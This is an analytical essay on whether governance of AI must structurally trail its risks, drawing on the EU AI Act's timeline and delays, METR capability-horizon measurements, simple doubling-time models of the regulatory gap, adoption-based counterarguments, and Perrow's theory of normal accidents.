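# Can better frameworks end the lag between AI risk and its governance, or is the lag structural?

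## The claim that governance must trail risk, and who disputes it

Rules for a new technology usually take effect after the risks they address have appeared. With artificial intelligence, this delay has itself become a subject of dispute, because leading AI systems improve from month to month while major laws take years. Some scholars argue that the delay is inherent in governance and that no redesign of institutions will remove it. Others attribute it to slow procedures and think faster ones would eliminate most of it. Both sides can cite the European Union's AI Act as an example.

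### The AI Act, 2021 to 2028

The European Commission, which drafts EU law, proposed the Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI by use, with strict duties for systems that screen job applicants but not for spam filters. It had no category for general-purpose models, which one company trains and thousands of others then build on. During negotiations, the Council of the EU (the member states' governments) and the European Parliament added separate duties for the makers of such models. The law came into force in August 2024. Two years later, an amendment postponed its first duties on "high-risk" systems, days before they were due to start. "High-risk" covers AI for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, and AI inside products such as medical devices. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the main steps, and FEDIL, a Luxembourg industry federation, lists the old and new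 deadlines.

| Date | Step | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| December 2022 | Council adopts its position | 20 |
| December 2023 | Council and Parliament reach a deal | 32 |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | 39 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 51 |
| August 2026 | Original start for stand-alone high-risk systems | 63 |
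| August 2027 | Original start for high-risk AI in products | 75 |
| December 2027 | New start for stand-alone high-risk systems | 79 |
| August 2028 | New start for high-risk AI in products | 87 |

The postponement is the part of the lag for which it is easiest to judge whether a better framework would have helped. In the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers attributed it to delays in the technical standards that companies needed and in setting up the national authorities that would supervise them. Neither reason has much to do with AI moving too fast. If both had been ready, there would have been little reason to wait another sixteen months for stand-alone systems and twelve for AI in products. It is less clear whether standards can be ready on time. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, thought the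 four to five years it took to develop one international standard on AI risk management was far too long, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications.

The new dates also understate the delay. If a type and model of high-risk system is already lawfully on the market when the duties start, its provider can generally keep selling it without meeting those duties until its design changes significantly.

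The amendment took eight months to go from proposal to law, compared with thirty-nine for the Act. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, according to the law firm summary Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, and it was in force by 27 July 2026. Lawmakers also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, which Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links to the scandal over the chatbot Grok. The Parliament passed the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. So the EU can get from proposal to law within a year when the change is narrow and meets little opposition, but a first law on a whole technology is much harder to agree on.

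There is disagreement about why general-purpose models were missing from the proposal. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, rejects the common claim among critics of the EU that ChatGPT caught the negotiators by surprise when it arrived in late 2022. Risto Uuk heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that helped to shape these provisions, so he is not neutral, but he gives specific dates. His institute and others pointed out the omission in a public consultation in August 2021, four months after the proposal. Slovenia, then chairing the Council, raised the idea of treating general-purpose AI separately that November, and France pursued it through 2022. The Parliament added a tiered regime in June 2023.

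His chronology also supports the claim that governance must trail risk. Although the gap was known early, the duties on general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026, five years after the warning. IAPP's *Europe's rulebook for artificial intelligence takes shape* reports that the Council's late-2022 version would have left the detailed obligations for the Commission to work out within eighteen months of the law's entry into force. By Uuk's own account, it took ChatGPT to make the problem politically impossible to ignore.

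### Lag, gap and speed

People arguing about this history often conflate several quantities. *Lag* is the time between the appearance of a risk and an adequate response taking effect. *Gap* is how far the risk has grown beyond what the rules in force are designed to handle. A *framework* is a standing set of rules, bodies and procedures for governing a technology, and it may come from legislators, standards bodies or companies. Both the AI Act and a developer's own policy on which models it will release are frameworks.

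Two further terms have no settled meaning in writing on AI. *Risk velocity* here means how fast the danger from a technology grows or changes, measured as a doubling time where possible. *Governance tempo* means how fast institutions can notice a risk, decide on a response and put it into effect. Company risk managers already use "risk velocity" for the time between an event and its impact on the firm. In their sense, a power cut is a fast risk because it hits a factory within seconds, even if the danger of power cuts is no greater this year than last.

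Lag and gap need separate names because the same lag can leave gaps of different sizes. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. This is a measure of capability, and risk need not grow at the same rate. If some risk did, then by a rough calculation a one-year lag would leave it about 3.3 times larger than the rules allowed for if it doubled every seven months, and eight times larger if it doubled every four.

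Much of the dispute over the pacing problem is between people who are answering different questions. Some are asking whether the lag can be eliminated, and others whether it can be made short enough to do little harm. A person can consistently answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

The idea predates computers. In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn gave the name "cultural lag" to the period after a society's tools change but before its laws and customs adjust. One of his examples was industrial machinery, which injured workers for decades before American states adopted laws to compensate them.

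Larry Downes, who writes about technology and business, put the idea more sharply in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009). Policy analyst Adam Thierer, discussing the book on the Technology Liberation Front blog in 2018, quotes its central line: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Downes called this unavoidable and mostly welcomed it.

Exponential growth alone does not make rules proportionally more outdated over time. If a risk doubles at a steady rate and the lag stays fixed, the rules in force are always out of date by the same multiple. That multiple rises only if the growth speeds up or the lag gets longer. Downes's argument therefore depends as much on the second half of his sentence, about incremental institutions, as on the first.

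The lag's present name, "the pacing problem", is the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). In that book Gary Marchant, a legal scholar at Arizona State University, argued that technologies were accelerating while legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower to react over recent decades. If he was right about the slowing, part of the lag is recent. One of his examples looks like bad drafting. The US Congress tied certain pollution deadlines to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for a change in that standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to revise it periodically.

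Marchant did not conclude that the problem was beyond repair, and he listed remedies such as faster rule-making, laws that expire unless renewed, compulsory reviews, and rules that state principles instead of detailed prescriptions. In the book's introduction, Andrew Askland rejected the idea that lawyers should accept the gap as inevitable and learn to live with it, because he thought the consequences of failing to keep up were too serious. His argument is a reason to try to close the gap, but it does not show that the attempt would succeed.

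### The two positions

A lag is *structural* if it survives every redesign of the framework within stated limits on what may be changed. The strongest version of the structural claim is that governance responds to risk and so must come after it. Somebody has to notice the risk, enough people have to agree on what to do, and the decision has to reach the companies and machines it concerns. Each step takes time under any framework, and meanwhile the technology keeps changing and its makers adapt to the rules. Better institutions can shorten these steps but not eliminate them, and when a risk grows fast enough, even a short lag leaves a large gap between the risk and its governance.

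Few people hold without qualification that governance must trail risk. Downes comes close, as does Konstantinos Stylianou, a legal scholar whom Thierer quotes at length. Stylianou finds it almost impossible for traditional legislation to catch up, and expects the chase between law and technology to "probably always tip in favor of technology". But "traditional legislation" leaves room for other kinds of governance, and he advises that law should adapt to the technology and embrace it.

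The rival view attributes the lag to particular failures that someone could have fixed: a draft that sorts AI by use and overlooks models with many uses, a standards body that finishes late, an authority with no staff. Its proponents don't have to show that the lag can be eliminated. They hold that a framework that updates its own rules would catch much of what its first drafters missed. Uuk argues that the Act's negotiators adapted as the technology changed and left behind an office that can keep adapting, though he concedes that only enforcement will show whether that was enough.

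Thierer also disputes the structural claim, but on different grounds. He accepts that the pacing problem is real but doubts that it is a disaster, arguing that societies adjust to new tools and "muddle through", as they have before. His argument is more about how much harm the lag does than about how fast governance can move, and it relies on past technologies whose risks gave people time to adapt.

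Tekla Emborg's position is somewhere between the camps. In *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), written days after the deal on the Act, she named two ways to address the lag, speeding up oversight or slowing down technology. She supported wider powers for the Commission and a strong central AI office, but thought that even together they would probably not be enough to keep up with exponential change.

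### Being behind and having to be behind

Official reports are often cited in support of the structural claim, but most of them support something weaker. The clearest case is the ITU's 2025 report, which attributes the word "structural" to participants in its discussions, who described the pacing problem as more than a matter of timing. Several of them then called for shared early warning systems and governance models that adapt quickly, so they evidently meant that the problem is deep, not that it is incurable. More troublingly, one participant, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, said that progress in controlling AI systems is linear at best while capabilities grow exponentially. If so, a legislature could act immediately and still have no reliable safety method to require.

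The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) guided by more than a hundred experts, contrasts capabilities that improve significantly from month to month with major legislation that typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. This is a claim about present speeds. They also judge that some of the obstacles have eased since January 2025, partly because several jurisdictions have set up transparency and incident-reporting schemes. At least some of the obstacles are therefore not fixed.

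The United Nations (2026) used stronger language in its July 2026 press release on the first report of its scientific panel on AI, warning that current safeguards "cannot keep pace". Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the panel, said capabilities were outpacing governments' ability to adapt. The report is more hopeful in places, calling the evidence dilemma (the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late) "serious but not insurmountable". That phrase closes a discussion of how to test AI systems, so it applies to the supply of evidence and not to the whole lag. The panel also found little proof that existing governance instruments work in practice, which is a reason to be less confident that better ones will.

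### Four arguments for a structural lag

To get from "is behind" to "must be behind" takes an argument, and four are in circulation.

According to the argument from late knowledge, nobody can write a good rule for a harm not yet recognised, and by the time there is enough evidence, the technology may be hard to change. The early warning about general-purpose models is evidence against a simple version of this argument.

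According to the argument from delayed feedback, governance lags behind risk even if regulators know what to look for. They base their corrections on what earlier models and rules did, so each correction fits past conditions.

The argument from legitimacy is that a government could in principle act within days, but consultation, votes and appeals take longer. These steps are much of the reason people accept the result. Emborg noted that giving the Commission wide powers, which would skip some of them, would sacrifice some democratic legitimacy.

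The argument from competition applies even when the risks are well understood and decisions are quick. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer that holds back a model for further testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Countries face a similar choice when they suspect that others will not adopt comparable safeguards. On this argument, a rule adopted quickly in one place can leave the risk growing elsewhere.

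## What the lag consists of and how to measure it

The argument from late knowledge is about the time it takes to see a risk, while the argument from legitimacy is about the time it takes to agree on a response. Dividing the lag into parts makes it easier to ask which of them is unavoidable.

*Recognition* runs from the appearance of a risk until someone who can act on it has good evidence. *Decision* lasts until an institution adopts a rule. *Implementation* lasts until the rule binds companies and somebody can enforce it. *Effect* is the remaining time until behaviour has changed enough to reduce the danger.

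It took five years to get from the first warning to enforcement of the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models: 36 months to bring the law into force, 12 more to apply the duties, and another 12 before the Commission could enforce them. It is not yet known how much safer the duties have made the models. It is also unclear how much of the first 36 months was spent recognizing the risk, because that depends on whether recognition came when campaigners saw the risk or later, when ChatGPT convinced politicians.

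### Inside and outside lags

Economists have long divided policy delays in a similar way. In *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), Milton Friedman distinguished the delay in seeing that action is needed, the delay in taking it, and the delay before it has results. Later writers called the first two the inside lag, because they occur inside government, and the third the outside lag. A central bank can change interest rates at a single meeting, but the economy takes many months to respond. A tax cut may spend a year in the legislature and then reach households within weeks.

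AI regulation so far looks more like the tax cut, with most of the delay coming before any rule binds. Economic policy also offers a way to cut the inside lag to almost nothing. Spending on unemployment benefits rises without a vote as people lose their jobs. A pre-agreed trigger, a threshold that sets off a stated action without a new decision, would do the same for a technology. Triggers are of little use against surprises, because someone has to foresee an event well enough to write the threshold.

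Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, divides the lag differently for AI that works through robots and other machines. Observational lag is the time until deployment and its effects on work become reliably visible. Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response. Distributive lag is the time between measurable effects on wages, hours or regional employment and the arrival of help for the people affected. Observational lag corresponds to recognition, and institutional lag to most of decision and implementation. Distributive lag has no close counterpart in Friedman's scheme because it concerns whether help reaches particular people rather than whether the economy as a whole recovers.

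Liu does not count public statements or preliminary consultations as ending the institutional lag, but he does count a formal regulatory review. That seems too generous, since a regulator can open a review years before it makes anyone safer. He also warns, more usefully, that a regulator may respond quickly to every deployment it can see and still be far behind if companies report only a small share of them.

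Liu also proposes a remedy for each lag: standard reports on deployment for the observational lag, clear responsibility along the supply chain for the institutional one, and automatic funds for retraining and wage insurance for the distributive one. Triggers connect the first two. In his warehouse example, a review would start if robots' operating hours rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fell by more than 10%. He says these thresholds are illustrative and unvalidated. He expects such measures to bound and reduce the lag, not eliminate it.

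Of the four parts of the lag, implementation looks the easiest to shorten, because standards bodies and supervisory authorities can begin work before a law passes. An earlier start might have spared the EU from postponing its high-risk duties. Recognition is faster if developers must report incidents and let outsiders test their models, though it still takes at least as long as a test. Legislators can shorten decisions by delegating power or setting triggers, but consultation, votes and appeals take time for reasons other than inefficiency. The delay before a law has an effect depends partly on how it is drafted. A developer can quickly change a model on its own servers, but an exemption for products already on the market, such as the EU's, can keep old systems in use for years.

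### How far a risk outgrows its rules

Suppose a measure of risk doubles every D months, and the rules in force reflect the world as it was L months ago. The measure has doubled L/D times since then, so it is now 2^(L/D) times the level the rules were made for.

| Age of the rules (L) | D = 7 months | D = 4 months | D = 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 35 | 512 | 262,144 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 64 |
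| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8 |

These numbers are illustrative. With D at four months, cutting L from 36 months to 12 reduces the factor from 512 to 8. If D then falls to two months, the factor rises to 64, even though the institutions are as fast as before. Halving the doubling time has the same effect on the factor as doubling the age of the rules.

The formula also distinguishes eliminating the lag from keeping it tolerable. The factor is 1, meaning there is no gap, only when L is zero. A society that could tolerate twice the risk its rules assumed would only need to keep L no longer than D. One that could tolerate eight times the risk could let L reach three times D. At a doubling time of four months, those limits are four months and a year.

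L is the age of the information in the rules, which can differ from the lag. Negotiators settled the main terms for general-purpose models in December 2023. When the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, those terms were 32 months old, but five years had passed since the first warnings.

Rules also age between revisions. If an institution revises its rules every P months, using information that is L months old when each revision takes effect, that information is L + P months old just before the next revision. With D at four months, L at 12 and a review every 36 months, the factor starts at 8 and reaches 4,096 just before the next revision. Annual reviews would lower the peak to 64, while halving L to six months and keeping the three-year cycle would lower it only to about 1,450. In this example, the institution gains far more by reviewing its rules more often than by making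 each review quicker.

This argument depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that the risk grows exponentially. If it grew by a fixed amount each month, cutting the age of the rules by two-thirds would cut the gap by only two-thirds. The second is that a rule's adequacy depends on the size of the risk. This is true of a safety test designed for last year's models, but much less true of a ban on making sexual images of real people without their consent, which does not go out of date when image generators improve.

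### How long rule-making takes

The best long-run figures come from outside AI. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 58 significant standards that the workplace-safety regulator OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. The standards took more than seven years on average, but individual ones took anywhere from 15 months to 19 years, so the average is a poor guide to the shortest time possible.

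According to European Parliament figures for 2014 to 2019, EU laws agreed at first reading, which were the great majority, took about eighteen months on average. The AI Act took more than twice that long, and its 2026 amendment took less than half that long. The table also includes the international standard on AI risk management from ISO and IEC.

| Process | Months | Doublings in that time, if D = 4 |
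|---|---|---|
| US workplace-safety standards, average | more than 84 | more than 21 |
| ISO/IEC standard on AI risk management | 48–60 | 12–15 |
| EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 39 | nearly 10 |
| EU laws agreed at first reading, average | about 18 | 4 or 5 |
| 2026 amendment to the AI Act | 8 | 2 |

The right-hand column should not be taken too literally. Twenty-one doublings multiply a danger by about two million, and any real danger would probably reach some limit before growing that much in seven years. The formula is more believable over one or two years.

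These durations also leave out much of the lag. They start when an institution takes up a subject or publishes a proposal, so they mostly exclude the time it took to recognise the problem. The eight months for the amendment, for instance, do not include the time it took officials to realise that the standards would be late. The durations also end when the institution adopts the text or the law enters into force, before most of the duties apply.

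### How fast AI is moving

The most widely used measure of AI's pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs. Testers give the model more than a hundred tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fit a curve relating its chance of success to task length. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for two hours, or that it can do everything a person does in two hours.

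METR's original data showed the horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, as METR (2026) noted when it expanded its set of tasks in January. Growth has since been faster. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

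The growth rate of the time horizon is more certain than its length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels out of the gap calculation. However, small errors in the doubling time, D, have a large effect when rules are old. Moving D from 4 months to 3.6 raises the factor from 8 to about 10 for 12-month-old rules, but from 512 to 1,024 for 36-month-old rules.

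Equal doublings of the time horizon need not be equal steps in difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling. The best models passed the range some time ago, so the finding casts more doubt on the early trend than on its current slope.

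In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published a second measure, the pretraining loss of the company's models, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Loss is a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better, and pretraining loss is measured after the first stage of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data covered 13 models, all tested on code that OpenAI had held back from training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster.

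This does not mean that AI became seven times more dangerous per year, or that D fell to a seventh, because loss has no doubling time and captures only part of what makes a model capable. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability.

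The sudden change may also have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up this stage of training, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. The change would then be a catch-up that may not last. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) questions the measurement, partly because it used little test data and may not have corrected for a change in how models divide up text. Capability indices do not show the same break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers to explain this mismatch, which is that models differ in how well they turn longer output into better answers.

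Evidence for some acceleration also comes from measures other than loss. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of it in three of four capability measures in April, and attributed it to reasoning models. METR later examined Anthropic from the inside and found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. A doubled pace would cut D from four months to two, though the latest 3.6-month figure may already include some of the speed-up.

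Measuring this progress also takes time, which adds to the time recognition takes. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and it doesn't evaluate every one. In May 2026 it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above sixteen hours. Forecasts don't fill the gap very well. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra guessed a median of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written on 5 March, Cotra (2026) already called her software forecasts much too conservative. A new model had reached about twelve hours, though the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

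Some of the delay in recognition comes from limited access to evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the testers see internal evidence but redacted most of what the testers found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The public and most regulators therefore have METR's conclusion but cannot check it. A law could change who sees such evidence, so this part of the delay is open to reform.

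### Capability, adoption or harm

All of these measures track what models can do. Regulators care about harm, which also depends on adoption, meaning whether people and organisations use the models and for what. If harm follows adoption and adoption is slow, a capability that doubles every four months is the wrong measure of how fast regulators need to act.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products and spreading those products through the economy. They argue that the last step is slow because organisations have to rearrange their work, and that it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the jobs. Counting users can exaggerate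 the speed of change. One survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use made up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

Measured against the pace of adoption, a three-year lag looks much less alarming. If the use of AI in some risky setting doubled every four years (another illustrative number), three-year-old rules would apply to a risk only 1.7 times larger than the one they were made for. Regulators would have time to watch early users, find out what goes wrong and write rules about it. Liu offers some support from robotics, where deployment takes capital, safety certification and changes to each site. But he adds that once a fleet of robots is in place, a software update could quickly spread a new ability through it.

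Newer evidence from inside AI companies also supports part of the argument. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark projections with data from OpenAI and Google on their staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. A constant difference would leave the doubling time unchanged. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the projections implied, which would mean a longer D for real work. He acknowledges the objection that Anthropic, which has published less data, may be ahead.

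METR's November update included more open-ended work, such as designing new tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. In his most recent comments, Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fell short on such tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). He welcomed the new kind of test and said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

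One reply is that people now adopt AI without waiting for their organisations. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the writer Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, pointed to professionals who were already using chatbots in this way. According to Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan's *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (2026), staff across Whitehall had been using generative AI tools for months by the time Britain's Cabinet Office warned civil servants in 2023 not to put sensitive data into them. An employee can take up a new tool in minutes, while a rule for it takes months or years. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that drafting letters with a chatbot is shallow adoption and does little to reorganise a ministry, but even shallow adoption can leak confidential data.

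A more serious difficulty is that some harms require hardly any adoption. One group with a capable model could attempt a cyberattack or seek help with a biological weapon, however slowly hospitals and banks adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that misuse is a risk and would put most of the defences downstream, for example in the security of the systems under attack. That may well be right, but defenders would then have to keep up with what attackers can do, so the lag would again have to be measured against advances in AI capability.

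AI research is the other exception, because a developer can use a new model to help build the next one before anyone outside the company has access to it. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is correct, this has already helped to double the pace of progress there. A regulator of AI developers therefore can't rely on slow adoption when timing its rules, the way a health regulator reasonably can with hospitals.

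## What "structural" means and how the claim could be tested

Measurements can show how long a lag is, but not whether it is unavoidable. People who think it is usually call it "structural", a word they use loosely. IAPP's *The AI governance conversation is happening in the wrong room*, an article for people who run AI governance in companies, calls slow regulation "a structural reality". Its evidence is the writer's 25 years of watching technology outpace regulatory guidance. That experience is a good reason to expect regulators to be slow next year, but it doesn't explain why they are slow.

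*Governing at Machine Speed* (2026), which proposes automatic enforcement of policies on AI agents, lists three "structural deficiencies". People review decisions too slowly to stop an intruder who moves through a network in 27 seconds. Companies actively monitor only 47.1% of the agents they have deployed. The person in charge of AI governance often lacks the authority to halt a deployment. A company could choose to monitor all its agents and give that person the authority, but it could not make its staff notice, evaluate and act in 27 seconds.

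### Four senses of the word

The strongest version of the claim is that governance lags by definition, because it responds to risk and so must come after it. If this were right, no reform could help. But much of the law doesn't work this way. *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 article in a Harvard law journal, counts among law's oldest virtues its generality, meaning that it applies across time and circumstances. Laws against fraud covered fraud by voice cloning before anybody had cloned a voice. Bennett Moses (2007) adds in *Recurring Dilemmas* that not every technology generates litigation. This version of the claim is therefore plausible only for risks that existing law handles badly, and even there a legislature can sometimes act on a forecast.

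A lag may instead follow from limits on knowledge and control that no institution can change. Nobody can test a model before it exists, or observe a product's ten-year effects in its first year. The arguments from late knowledge and delayed feedback rest on such limits, which set a minimum lag. That minimum varies widely, because institutions can respond much sooner to a danger that shows up in a two-week test than to one that takes ten years to appear.

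Incentives can also sustain a lag. According to the argument from competition, every developer and country might prefer stricter rules for all, but each loses by adopting them alone. The lag then lasts until several of them act together, which a treaty could in principle achieve but a single legislature could not.

Finally, the lag may come only from present design, which is what opponents of the structural claim mean by a fixable defect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of some current rules that use the amount of computing power used to train a model to decide which risk-management duties apply. Developers can now improve a model's abilities by using more computing power when it answers questions, so a threshold based on training may miss the improvement. Legislators could choose a different threshold. The defect would no longer be one of design if developers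 could get around every measurable threshold.

It is hard to say whether the argument from legitimacy shows that the lag is structural. Consultation and votes are features of the present design, and a parliament could shorten them. But someone who thinks that rules imposed without consent are not governance at all will see them as part of what governance means. Arguing about definitions won't settle this, so it is better to state what the proposed reform is allowed to change.

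### The redesign test

The test begins with a list of what may be changed: procedures, budgets, powers, constitutions, and perhaps the speed of the technology itself. Whether slowing the technology counts as a better framework is a separate dispute. If a harmful lag would remain no matter which changes on the list were made, it is structural relative to that list.

L-min is the shortest lag that any permitted framework could achieve, and L-safe is the longest lag that does little harm. A harmful lag is structural when L-min is greater than L-safe. If the information in the rules is as old as the lag, the earlier doubling formula gives L-safe = D × log₂ k for a society that can tolerate k times the risk its rules assumed. The table uses invented lags and sets k at eight, so L-safe is three times D.

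| What may change | L-min (months) | D (months) | L-safe (months) | Harmful lag structural? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets only | 24 | 4 | 12 | Yes |
| Budgets, procedures and powers | 9 | 4 | 12 | No |
| The same, after the technology speeds up | 9 | 2 | 6 | Yes |
| The same, plus the technology's speed | 9 | 4 | 12 | No |

Anyone can get the verdict they want by choosing which options to list as available to reformers. Adding an option can only help the reformers, because they need not use it, so a lag that persists under one list also persists under any shorter list drawn from it, but may not persist under a longer one. The 27-second intrusion is a simple example. If a person must approve every response, the delay is what *Governing at Machine Speed* calls "an architectural impossibility", but it isn't if software may cut off the intruder and ask a person afterwards.

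A structural claim is also harder to prove than to refute. One working framework would refute it, but proving it requires an argument for why every framework it covers would fail. A long record of failures is not enough, because the claim usually covers frameworks that nobody has tried.

*What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (Haslanger 2015) illustrates structural explanation with an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance that a class of fifty will get one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful exam and gets the A. The quality of her exam doesn't fully explain the grade, since fifty exams as good as hers would still have produced only one A. She got it because hers was the best, given the curve. Why there was only one A is a different question, and the answer is that the teacher chose to grade that way.

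Claims about lag usually have an unstated "given" too. If someone says the AI Act had to take as long as it did, the given can't just be that the Council and the Parliament both had to agree, because both also had to agree on the much quicker 2026 amendment.

Haslanger also says that a good structural explanation is stable, meaning that it still holds when the details change. If a dog treat is inside a ball that rolls into a gully, the treat would have ended up there even if she had thrown the ball higher or with a spin. We can test the governance lag the same way by imagining more diligent people in the same jobs. If the lag would shrink to something harmless, the problem was the people. Haslanger quotes Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit on a common worry about structural explanations, which is that it is often unclear how a structure affects individuals except through what they think. A structural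 claim about AI should meet that worry by identifying who is stuck and what stops them. The argument from competition does this, unlike the claim that institutions are slow.

The list also needs a deadline. Ross (2023), in *What is social structural explanation?*, treats structures as constraints that stay relatively fixed over the period of interest. In an example she takes from Haslanger, a man loses his factory job because the city cancels the only bus that would get him there by six o'clock. He can't change the timetable by Monday, though voters might change it in a few years. A constitution is similarly fixed for anyone concerned with the next two years of AI. At a doubling time of four months, the risk doubles six times in two years, so a reform that is eventually possible may arrive when the risk is 64 times larger.

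### Late is not the same as too late

The claim that the lag can't be zero (L-min > 0) is nearly trivial. The claim that the lag must do harm is harder to establish, because it requires showing that L-min is greater than L-safe. Many arguments move from the first claim to the second without estimating either quantity. A fire brigade always arrives after the fire has started, but whether the town burns down depends on how fast fires spread and how far away the station is.

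The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* treats it as normal for rules to follow innovation, and reserves "pacing problem" for an "inordinate and unreasonable lag". Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, goes further, using finance theory to argue that delaying AI bills is valuable in itself, because a government that changes its rules for every innovation risks getting them wrong. If so, the best lag is longer than the shortest possible one. This argument is persuasive when a bad rule would be hard to repeal and waiting would do little harm, but the same reasoning favours acting early when the harm would be large and permanent.

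If society could not tolerate even a small increase in the risk, k is close to 1, L-safe is close to zero, and almost any lag is too long. In that case, "governance is always late" nearly implies "governance will fail". Even so, a risk can exist for some time before it causes harm. A model that could help someone make a weapon is dangerous from the day it is available, but a rule that takes effect a month later may still be in place before anyone tries. Anyone who argues from the first claim to the second needs to say how long that interval is.

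### The dispute over normal accidents

Safety researchers have had a similar argument since the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A *Book Review* written for an Ohio University course describes how the accident began. Pumps in the secondary cooling system stopped. Emergency pumps started, but workers had closed their valves during maintenance two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the lights that would have shown this. Then a relief valve stuck open, while its indicator light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. All this happened within thirteen seconds. The operators, following standard procedure, cut back the emergency cooling water.

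In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) and his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow concluded that better training or equipment would not prevent accidents in some systems. Small failures in these systems combine in ways that nobody expected, which he called interactive complexity. The parts are also tightly coupled, so trouble spreads before the operators can work out what is happening. Perrow wrote that accidents in systems with both features "cannot be prevented", and that extra safety devices can make things worse by adding complexity. He called these accidents normal because they are inevitable in such systems, even if they are rare.

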